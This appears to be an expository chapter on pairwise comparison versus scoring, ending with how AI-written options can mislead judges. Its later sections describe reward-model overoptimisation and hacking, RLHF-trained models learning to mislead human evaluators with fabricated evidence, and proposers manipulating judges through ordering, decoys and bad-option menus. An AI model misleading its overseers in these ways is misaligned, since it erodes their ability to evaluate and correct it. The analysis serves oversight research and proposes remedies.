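People often give different answers when they compare the same two similar things twice, such as two weights. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a *law of comparative judgment* to explain this. Each option has a fixed value $v$, but the judge perceives it with a random error that changes from one occasion to the next, and picks whichever option seems better at the time. In the simplest version the errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$. The judge then prefers A to B with probability

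$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{v(A)-v(B)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. If A is better than B by exactly one $\sigma$, the judge picks A about 76% of the time.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar but simpler model, which Christiano and colleagues later used to train their backflipping robot. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that A beats B are $e^{v(A)-v(B)}$ to 1, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B and B beats C, each three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, and the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If researchers find that A beats C only 60% of the time, no set of values fits all three results.

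The judge's mistakes are useful because their frequency shows roughly how far apart the options are. A judge who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the options.

### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Some examiners grade schoolwork by *comparative judgement*. They repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a computer fits a Bradley–Terry model to their choices to give every essay a score. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 such datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 100 essays, that means 500 comparisons, out of 4,950 possible pairs.

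Advocates have said that comparative judgement is more *reliable* than ordinary marking, meaning that a second group of judges would come closer to reproducing the same scores. The usual coefficient is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the scores}}{\text{variance of the scores}}.$$

Much of the evidence for very high reliability came from adaptive systems, which try to learn more from each comparison by pairing essays that have done about equally well so far. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed by simulation that such pairing can substantially inflate the reliability coefficient. Vitello and Bramley (*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, 2017) followed this up with real essays from GCSE English, an exam pupils in England take at about 16.

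Adaptive pairing inflates the coefficient because it spreads the scores out, and the coefficient counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 16 essays are equally good and the judges decide by tossing coins. If winners always meet winners, one essay will win its first four matches, and its later opponents will also have good records, so the model scores it far above the rest. With random pairs, an essay that won four times would mostly have beaten average opponents, so the model would put it less far ahead. If the variance of the scores rises from 4 to 9 while the estimated error stays at 1, the coefficient rises from 0.75 to 0.89, although the judges are no better.

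After this criticism, No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped looking into an adaptive system of its own. Kinnear and colleagues still think the coefficient can serve as a proxy for agreement between judges, but recommend requiring at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

Comparisons can produce a reproducible scale, but the strongest claims that they work better than marking relied on a flawed measure. Reproducible scores can also be wrong. If every judge is swayed by neat handwriting, two groups of judges will agree closely and both will overrate neat essays. Reliability also depends on expertise, and according to research at Loughborough University, students who compare one another's work produce more reliable scores than non-experts but less reliable scores than experts.

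### Seeing options together or separately

In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |

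Hsee's explanation was that few people can judge whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with twice as many, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

This probably helped the buyers, since entries matter more than the cover to someone who wants to look things up. But a side-by-side comparison can also draw attention to something unimportant. Hsee and Jiao Zhang called this *distinction bias* in 2004. For example, a shopper who sees two televisions next to each other might pay a lot more for a slightly sharper picture, then never notice the difference at home, where there is only one screen. Someone comparing two AI-written reports could prefer the one with 40 references to the one with 30, because counting references is much easier than checking whether they support the conclusion.

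### Hard trade-offs

Comparisons become less accurate when each option is better in some ways and worse in others. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measured this with phone plans. Participants chose plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so one plan in each pair was the cheaper one, and they could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. Here are three of the plans, with the total cost for someone who uses 10 GB a month:

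| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB | Total for 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11.00 | $3.45 | $45.50 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 | $48.00 |
| C | $10.95 | $4.45 | $55.45 |

It's easy to see that A is better than C, because A's fee is only five cents higher and its data is much cheaper. B is also better than C, but a judge has to weigh $21.05 more in fees against $28.50 less for data. Shubatt and Yang express the ease of a comparison as a ratio:

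$$\frac{\text{difference in total value}}{\text{sum of the differences on each feature, ignoring their signs}}.$$

For A and C this is 9.95 / 10.05, or 0.99. For B and C it is 7.45 / 49.55, or 0.15.

The experiment covered 662 pairs of plans with two to four features. When participants saw the same pair again, they changed their answer about 5% of the time if the ratio was close to 1, and more than four times as often if it was at its lowest. They also chose the more expensive plan more often when the ratio was low. The pattern remained after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the price difference, so it wasn't just because the harder pairs were closer in price. The researchers also found the pattern in choices between payments on different dates and in choices between lotteries, where people changed their answers in 16% of the easiest cases and nearly 30% of the hardest.

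Most participants didn't report using a calculator, though a few multiplications would have given the right answer in each case. The parcel company's planner can avoid this kind of mistake by entering both networks in the spreadsheet. But if one network is cheaper and the other is more resilient, the spreadsheet doesn't show how much resilience is worth.

People have trouble with scoring too. In another of Shubatt and Yang's experiments, 151 participants considered safe lotteries, such as a 98% chance of $4.50, and risky ones, such as a 23% chance of $19.50. These two pay almost the same on average, $4.41 and $4.49. When participants chose between a safe lottery and a risky one, they mostly took the safe one. When they stated how much guaranteed money each lottery was worth, they valued the risky ones more highly. Other participants stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each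 lottery, and valued the safe ones more highly.

Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that when people can't easily place an option on a scale, they give it a value too close to the middle. A 23% chance of $19.50 is hard to compare with an amount of money, so people tend to price it too high. Changing the unit changes which lotteries are hard to place. In their model, direct choices are noisy but don't have this bias, which is a reason to prefer comparison to scoring when the scale is unfamiliar.

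### How often annotators agree

Preference training usually has no set of correct answers to check against, so developers measure how often annotators agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

An agreement rate of 73% can mean that individual annotators are more accurate than that. If every pair has a right answer, and each annotator independently finds it with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability

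$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is 73% when $p$ is about 84%. However, annotators who all favour long answers will agree more often without being more accurate. Other disagreements may be differences of taste, with nobody mistaken.

### What an even split of votes means

If half the annotators prefer A and half prefer B, a Bradley–Terry model concludes that A and B are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one of them could be much better in a way that most people don't notice. In Xing's model, if $p$ is the share of votes for A, then

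$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A would seem after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much people attend to the relevant difference, and $\eta$ is any habitual preference, such as for the answer shown first. If $\eta$ is zero, A gets 52.5% of the votes when $\Delta = 0.1$ and people give the difference their full attention ($\beta = 1$), and also when $\Delta = 2$ but $\beta$ is only 0.05.

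Collecting more votes doesn't help distinguish these two cases, because both produce the same split however many people vote. Low attention also increases the number of votes needed to identify the better option. If people split 55 to 45, Xing's bound implies that any method needs at least 81 votes to identify the better option with at most a 5% chance of error. Halving attention narrows the split to 52.5 to 47.5 and raises the minimum to 324 votes, and with no attention, no number of votes is enough.

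Uneven attention can even make the fitted model reverse the true order. In Xing's example, A is the best of three options, B is second and C is last. Suppose each pair gets 100 votes:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 88 to 12 |

The majority picks the better option in every pair. But when all pairs get the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total votes, so it puts B (40 + 88 = 128) ahead of A (60 + 60 = 120). This could happen if B and C are laid out in the same way, so that C's mistake is obvious next to B, while A takes a different approach and is hard to compare with either. A system trained on the fitted values would then learn to produce answers like B, even though most people preferred A in a direct comparison.

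Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the log odds of each model beating the next would add up to zero around every loop of models, apart from chance variation. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation was cyclical, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model held. The excess is probably real ($p = 0.008$) but small. Xing notes that it might have nothing to do with attention, because combining votes from different people on different questions can also create cycles.

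A good fit to a Bradley–Terry model wouldn't have been very reassuring, because votes can fit the model perfectly and still rank the options wrongly. This can happen if people like a familiar format, since each option then gains or loses a fixed amount in every comparison because of its format.

### Whether people know they have found the best option

Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people packing problems like the crate examples, but with more items and values that didn't simply match the weights. A computer added up the weight and value of each packing. Participants attempted eight problems twice each, had four minutes per attempt, and earned more when the items they packed had a higher total value.

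People found the best packing in only 37% of attempts, but their packings were worth, on average, 97.4% as much as the best one, compared with 85.3% for filling the crate at random. They came closest to the best value on the problems where the fewest people found the best packing.

Of those who found the best packing at their first attempt, 31% failed to find it at the second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that participants mostly didn't realise they had found it. This seems a little too strong, because most of these participants found the best packing again, and nobody asked them whether they had recognised it. A person who had recognised it might have forgotten which items it contained. But the timing supports the inference to some extent, because participants typically kept searching long after they had stopped making progress. Someone who knew that no better packing existed would have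 had no reason to continue.

### Models that compare and models that score

Developers often have a model write several answers to a question and then have a model judge pick one. The judge can score each answer alone (*pointwise* judging) or compare answers in pairs. On mathematics and programming problems, researchers can check the chosen answer against a known solution or a set of tests.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested scoring programs one at a time against comparing them in pairs, where the judge saw two programs together and gave each a score. Both methods used the same 1–10 scale. With 16 programs per problem from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, scoring picked a correct program for 66.1% of problems in the CodeContests set, and comparing did so for 73.3%. On 300 real software bugs with eight proposed fixes each, scoring picked a working fix for 28.3% and comparing for 33.3%, a difference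 of 15 bugs. Always taking the first fix solved 26.3%.

Scoring often failed because the judge gave too many high marks. On one problem, it gave 12 of the 16 programs a score of 10 out of 10, though only four were correct. On another, the only correct program received 8 and a wrong one received 10. When the judge compared two programs side by side, it could notice that one used a much faster method than the other.

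Comparing 16 programs takes up to 48 comparisons, while scoring them takes 16 evaluations. But when Singh and colleagues gave each method a total of 64 calls to a small model, including the calls that wrote the programs, comparing still chose a correct program more often, about 45% of the time versus about 33% for scoring. They paired programs with similar records, much as adaptive essay marking does. This pairing can't have inflated the results, because they counted how many of the chosen programs passed the tests and didn't rely on a reliability coefficient.

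The choice of judge can matter more than the method of judging. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, had a small model carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. At each step it proposed eight commands, and a judge picked one to run. Without a judge, the model completed 50.0% of tasks. When the same model was the judge, it completed 51.0% by picking from a list of all eight, slightly more by scoring them, and 54.8% by comparing every pair. Comparing every pair took 28 comparisons per step, and the judge wrote about 18 times as much text as when scoring. When a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked from the list, the small model completed 68.0% of tasks.

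These judges had to predict what a command would do, which is like choosing a depot site before designing the rest of the network. Even after Kang and colleagues trained the small model to imitate the stronger judge, about two thirds of its clear mistakes came from misunderstanding what a command would do or whether it could run.

### Specific questions

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes a system that puts eight answers into a knockout tournament. In each match, five judges each check a different aspect, such as logical errors or neglected special cases, and vote for the answer they prefer. The table shows the percentage of problems from two American mathematics competitions for which each method picked a correct answer. For these results, GPT-5.2 wrote the answers and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them.

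| Method | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once which answer is better | 66.7 | 28.0 |
| Ask the same question five times and take the majority | 69.3 | 31.2 |
| Five specialised judges approve or reject each answer alone | 78.0 | 36.6 |
| Five specialised judges compare the answers | 82.7 | 39.8 |

Judges with the same specialities did better when they compared options than when they approved each one separately. But separate approval by specialists beat five general comparisons on both competitions, and in nine of the ten settings where Guan and Du tried both methods. Asking a judge to compare options therefore doesn't replace telling the judge what to look for.

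In matches between a correct and an incorrect answer, the majority of the specialists chose the correct one between 78% and 92% of the time, depending on the task. Even small error rates add up over a tournament. If only one of eight answers is correct, it has to win three matches, and with an 85% chance of winning each, it wins all three about 61% of the time. Picking at random would find it 12.5% of the time. The chance of ending with a correct answer is higher when more than one is correct, which is often the case.

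A tournament produces a winner even when every answer is wrong. GPT-5.2 generated 16 answers to each HMMT problem. For 57% of the problems, none of the 16 was correct, while the judges passed over a correct answer for only about 1%. Someone would still have to check whether each winner is correct before using it.

### Accepting or rejecting a single answer

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both writers and judges on 12 sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges saw one answer at a time and had to call it correct or incorrect.

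Judges usually accepted correct answers but often missed errors by stronger models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Zhou and colleagues used problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap wasn't just due to the strong model failing only on harder problems. They suggest that wrong answers from weak models tend to contain contradictions, while those from strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

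This makes acceptance much less informative. Suppose half of all answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, about 74% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, that share falls to about 52%, hardly better than the 50% it would get by accepting everything.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test comparisons, so their results can't show whether the same judges would have noticed more errors if they had seen two answers side by side. The polished errors of strong models might also be hard to spot in a comparison, especially if both answers contain them.

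### Order effects and cycles

A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of its position, a bias that can't arise when answers are scored one at a time. When GPT-5-mini judged answers from GPT-5.2, it chose the first one only 32–36% of the time, depending on the task. With no preference for either position, this would have been about 50%. Guan and Du therefore asked every question in both orders and chose at random if the two replies disagreed. This removes the bias towards one position, but it doubles the number of judgements needed and leaves some comparisons decided by chance.

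The judges' preferences sometimes formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each specialised judge avoided cycles on 89–98% of all sets of three answers. Eight answers form 56 such sets, so a judge that is consistent on 95% of them still produces about three cycles. Cycles can make the winner depend on the tournament bracket, but shuffling the bracket changed the results only slightly, partly because many problems had several correct answers.

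Some researchers have found that comparing two answers is more prone to bias than scoring each one separately. Tripathi and colleagues reported in 2025 that irrelevant but appealing features, such as an assertive tone, reversed about 35% of model judges' comparisons but only 9% of their scores. Such features matter more if a proposer writes its answers to please the judge.

Comparing seems to work better than scoring when it draws attention to a difference that affects quality, such as a program's speed or the number of entries in a dictionary. It can work worse when the most noticeable difference is irrelevant to quality.

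### Five judges and their shared mistakes

Adding judges is an obvious way to reduce errors. If five judges are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 \approx 0.90.$$

The majority is right about 90% of the time. With more judges, it would almost always be right, a result the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

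If all five judges make the same mistakes, however, the majority is right only 75% of the time, the same as one judge. In an intermediate case, 15% of pairs contain a flaw that no judge notices, and the judges err independently on the rest, with each still right 75% of the time overall. A majority of five is then right about 84% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 85%.

In Guan and Du's general comparisons, asking the same model the same question five times raised the share of correct choices by less than four percentage points on both mathematics competitions. Guan and Du suggest that the five replies tend to share errors, and that judges with different specialities share errors less often.

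Using different models doesn't guarantee independence. Zhou and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o was better at catching the errors of weak models, but as the models being judged became stronger, both judges missed more errors and GPT-4o's advantage shrank.

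## What goes wrong when the proposer chooses the options

A judge who compares ordinary pairs of options accurately can do much worse when an AI system writes the options or decides which ones to show, even if the system doesn't intend this. In the simplest case, the proposer is honest and the judge is unbiased, but the judge still ends up believing something false about the winner.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

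Suppose the parcel company's planner can no longer trust the spreadsheet and has to estimate what each design would cost. The estimates are right on average, but their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €150,000. An AI system sends ten designs, each of which would really cost €4.1 million a year, and the planner picks the one with the lowest estimate. On average that estimate will be about €3.87 million, so the design seems to fit the €4 million budget even though all ten designs exceed it.

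Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. If all the options are equally good and the judge's errors are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the winner is simply the option with the luckiest error. The more options there are, the luckier the luckiest one is:

| Number of options | Average overrating of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
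| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The effect doesn't depend on the options being equal. Let $v$ be an option's true value and $\hat v$ the judge's estimate, let $w$ be the option the judge picks, and let $b$ be the one that is really best. The judge picked $w$, so $\hat v(w) \ge \hat v(b)$. And $b$ is the best, so $v(w) \le v(b)$. Subtracting gives

$$\hat v(w) - v(w) \;\ge\; \hat v(b) - v(b).$$

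The right-hand side is the judge's error on one fixed option. If the judge is unbiased, that error averages zero, so the judge can't underrate the winner on average.

The winner's average overrating shrinks when the options differ more. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and at three standard deviations apart it is only 0.07. The original paper printed 0.22 instead of 0.54, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction shows that the overrating shrinks more slowly than they had thought. Errors that all the options share also do less harm. If the planner has the price of diesel wrong, every design's estimate moves together, so picking the cheapest doesn't select for that mistake.

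The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the highest estimate is too optimistic, but the option with that estimate may still be the best bet. For the planner's ten designs, it makes no difference which one is chosen. The harm comes afterwards, when someone reads the winning estimate as evidence that the design is affordable.

The judge can also choose a worse option if some options are harder to understand than others. Suppose the planner also has a conventional design that will certainly cost €4 million. The ten unusual designs all cost more, but there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will seem cheaper. A proposer that sends many hard-to-evaluate designs therefore has a good chance of getting one chosen over a better design that everybody understands.

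Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the judge would have expected beforehand. If the options' true values vary as much as the judge's errors, and both follow bell curves, only half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is real. The correction works if the judge knows how much options vary and how large the errors are. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, asks where anyone would get those distributions, a fair question when a new kind of AI system has written the options.

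The judge may not know how many options the proposer considered. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 designs, predicts how the planner will rate each, and shows only the top two. If the predictions are accurate, the planner will overrate the better-looking design by about 2.5 standard deviations, as if picking the best of all 100, instead of the 0.56 expected with two unselected designs. The system can select only for errors that the judge would repeat, such as a weakness for tidy diagrams, because it can't predict one-off slips.

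### Selecting answers with a reward model

Developers do this kind of selection on purpose when they have a language model write $n$ answers to a question and keep the one a reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning also pushes towards high predicted reward, but does so by changing the language model itself.

To find out what happens to true quality along the way, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and then selected answers using the smaller ones. True quality rose at first and later fell, even though the predicted reward kept rising. For the best of $n$ answers, the gain in true quality followed

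$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for values up to 60,000.

The simple form of the optimiser's curse can't explain the fall in true quality. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a fixed share of any extra predicted reward is real, so true quality should keep rising, but more slowly than predicted reward. The errors among the highest-scoring options must therefore be worse than the simple form assumes.

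One candidate is a rare, very large error. Suppose that quality and the judge's usual errors both follow standard bell curves, but one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that guarantees it the top score. Let these answers be of exactly average quality, which we call zero. The best-scoring answer then has the following average quality:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one has the trick | Average true quality of the winner |
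|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

A judge with this flaw is accurate on ordinary pairs, because only about one pair in 500 contains the trick. Using the judge to choose from 100 answers works well, but using it to choose from 10,000 is no better than picking at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and their tails are sufficiently heavier than those of quality, an extremely high score is nearly always due to an extreme error. As the required score rises, the average quality of the options that reach it falls back to that of an ordinary option. If the errors are independent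 of quality but their tails are light enough, average quality instead rises without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly looked light-tailed, including when one scored 16,000 answers from a language model. A sample of that size would probably miss a one-in-a-million trick, so they also searched deliberately for text with very high scores, and found nothing dramatic. This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But their optimistic result requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think this probably isn't true in practice.

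*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including picking the best of $n$. That can't apply to every kind of error, since independent bell-curve errors never produce a fall. The paper proposes a remedy it calls hedging, which means finding the point at which to stop trusting higher scores and selecting less aggressively.

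Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain from $M$ comparisons. The argument is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different options, and the judge has learned nothing about any of the others. So the best the judge can hope for is the best of $2M$ options. If option values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and all the options are relevant to the question at hand, this exceeds the average by no more than

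$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2M)}.$$

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by less than 40%. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on datasets between those two sizes, again with a large model in place of people. The best true quality they could reach grew with dataset size at about the predicted rate.

Some researchers expect the fall to become far more serious with capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show that, under certain conditions, almost any objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. The trick example follows the same pattern, and the right limit there is roughly 100 answers.

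### Training against a human judge

Reward models stand in for people, and a person may easily spot a trick that fools a reward model. More worryingly, training may teach an AI system to fool people too. Wentworth's counting argument doesn't establish how likely a proposer is to write a convincing bad proposal, and training can change that likelihood.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training.) In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming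 experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run tests. Both tasks are threshold checks, though one of the reward models used in training was trained on people's comparisons of chatbot answers.

Training made the answers more convincing without making them noticeably more correct. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong answers to problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

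| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model fabricated more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become lazy.

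Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since questioned how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found from the code that training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model didn't see the passage at all. Under those conditions the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

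Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after giving both models the full passage and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as it had with the original code. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human part of the study. About a third of the programming problems had similar cuts, but they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect there.

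The original team replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers do cut long texts, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. That is reasonable to study, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's. The experiment shows that a model fools people more easily after training on a reward that can't detect the truth. It isn't good evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect, and in the rerun, being right was the easier way to earn reward. Christiano's view predicts the same result, since he holds that good work becomes the easier way to succeed once the evaluator is well informed.

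There is better evidence that selection can make an AI system more persuasive to people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had language models argue political positions with 76,977 British adults. In some conversations, the model drafted at least 12 replies each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With two open-weight models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It raised a small model's total effect from about 6 points to about 9. With commercial models the gain averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference.

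Most political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake. But Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

Optimising a model for persuasion doesn't always make it more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested written arguments on 835 Americans. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made it more persuasive, but further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments produced no detectable additional gain.

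Model judges are also vulnerable if the proposer can respond to their verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) tested this by challenging model judges after they had given a verdict. The judges' agreement with human preferences dropped from 67% to 48% when the challenge appealed to authority and always opposed the verdict. It dropped only from 63.7% to 60.5% in a test that balanced which side the challenges favoured. The larger drop is probably more relevant to a proposer that has just lost a comparison and is trying to reverse the result.

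### Choosing the order and the menu

A proposer can exploit even a judge who answers every question correctly by the judge's own rule. Suppose the planner ranks three networks on cost, speed and resilience. Given any two networks, the planner prefers the one that is better on most of these criteria.

| Network | Cost | Speed | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
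| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Network A beats network B on cost and resilience, B beats network C on cost and speed, and C beats A on speed and resilience. In a cycle like this, the last network to enter always wins, so the AI system can get any of the three accepted by presenting it last.

A proposer that can also invent options can do far more damage. Here each network has a score out of ten on each criterion, and each new one beats the one before it on two criteria out of three:

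| Network in the order shown | Cost | Speed | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current network | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| First replacement | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Second replacement | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Third replacement | 1 | 3 | 3 |

After three correct comparisons the planner has a network that is worse than the original on every criterion.

Richard McKelvey proved a general theorem of this kind about voting in 1976. In his model, options are points in a space with at least two dimensions, and each voter prefers points closer to a personal ideal. Unless the ideals are balanced in a very special way, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore reach any outcome, as long as the voters vote sincerely, without looking ahead. The theorem also applies to a single judge if the voters are replaced with criteria, each of which has its own ideal design.

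The judge in these examples counts the criteria each option wins and ignores how much better it is on each one. A judge who added up the scores in the second example would get 24, 19, 14 and 7 and refuse every replacement. But counting is common, and Guan and Du's specialised judges decide each match by majority vote. The order of matches hardly mattered in their case, but nobody had written those answers to exploit the voting rule.

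The proposer may also influence a choice by adding an option that nobody will pick. Suppose network P costs €3.6 million and delivers 90% of parcels the next day, while Q costs €3.9 million and delivers 96%. The planner finds it hard to choose. The AI system then adds a *decoy*, R, which costs €3.95 million and delivers 94%. Q is both cheaper and faster than R, whereas P is only cheaper, so R may make Q look like the obvious choice. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this effect in 1982 for products such as cars and beers. This was surprising because most theories of choice implied that adding an option can't raise the share of people who pick one of the others.

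Many researchers have reproduced the effect, but mainly with options described by a few numbers. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a rating. The same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that most of their many attempts to produce it had failed. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that nobody should expect it when people already have firm preferences or don't notice that one option is worse than another in every respect.

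So decoys probably have little influence on most everyday purchases. They deserve more attention here because an AI system will often present plans to a busy judge in a table of numbers, and it can choose a decoy that is obviously inferior.

### When both options are bad

A proposer needs none of these techniques if the judge will accept the winner of any pair. Suppose the company asks how to cut €200,000 from its costs, and the AI system offers two plans: stop inspecting the vans' brakes, or let drivers work 16-hour days. The manager may correctly pick the less dangerous one. Renegotiating the rent on the depots might have saved as much without hurting anybody, but the manager wouldn't discover that by comparing the two plans, however carefully.

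To get a particular plan approved, the proposer only needs to offer it alongside one that the judge will recognise as worse. Better judgement makes this easier, because an accurate judge reliably rejects the worse plan.

Preference data has the same gap. The contractors who trained Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot had no way to answer that both clips were bad.

### Remedies and their limits

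The most direct protection against a bad pair is a default that the judge knows is acceptable, such as last year's network, and that wins unless a new option beats it. The default has to stay fixed. In the series of replacements above, the planner ended up with the worst network because each replacement became the new default. Comparing the final network with the original would have exposed the problem, but it wouldn't have stopped the planner from accepting the first replacement, which wins on cost and speed despite having almost no resilience. When there is no acceptable default, the judge needs to be able to answer "neither" and ask for another pair, which takes time and may produce another bad one.

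A threshold check after the comparison also guards against two bad options, but only if the judge makes a new estimate. In the example where the planner's ten designs all cost €4.1 million, the winner's original estimate is under the €4 million budget about 95% of the time. A colleague who made a new estimate of the winner's cost, with errors of the same size but independent of the planner's, would wrongly pass it about 25% of the time. Averaging four such estimates would reduce this to about 9%.

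This protection weakens if the proposer can keep trying. If five unaffordable winners each get one fresh estimate, the chance that at least one passes is about 77%. The protection is also weaker when the colleague shares the planner's blind spots, and models often share blind spots with each other. For many plans, nobody can state a standard as clear as a budget.

Getting options from independent sources prevents one proposer from deciding what the choices are. If another system suggests renegotiating the rent, the manager no longer has to choose between bad brakes and exhausted drivers. But systems trained on similar data may leave out the same options. Having more options also leads to more overrating. The winner among ten equally good options is overrated by nearly three times as much as the winner of a pair. The extra options are usually still worth having, since one of them may well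 be better, but they make the fresh estimate more important.

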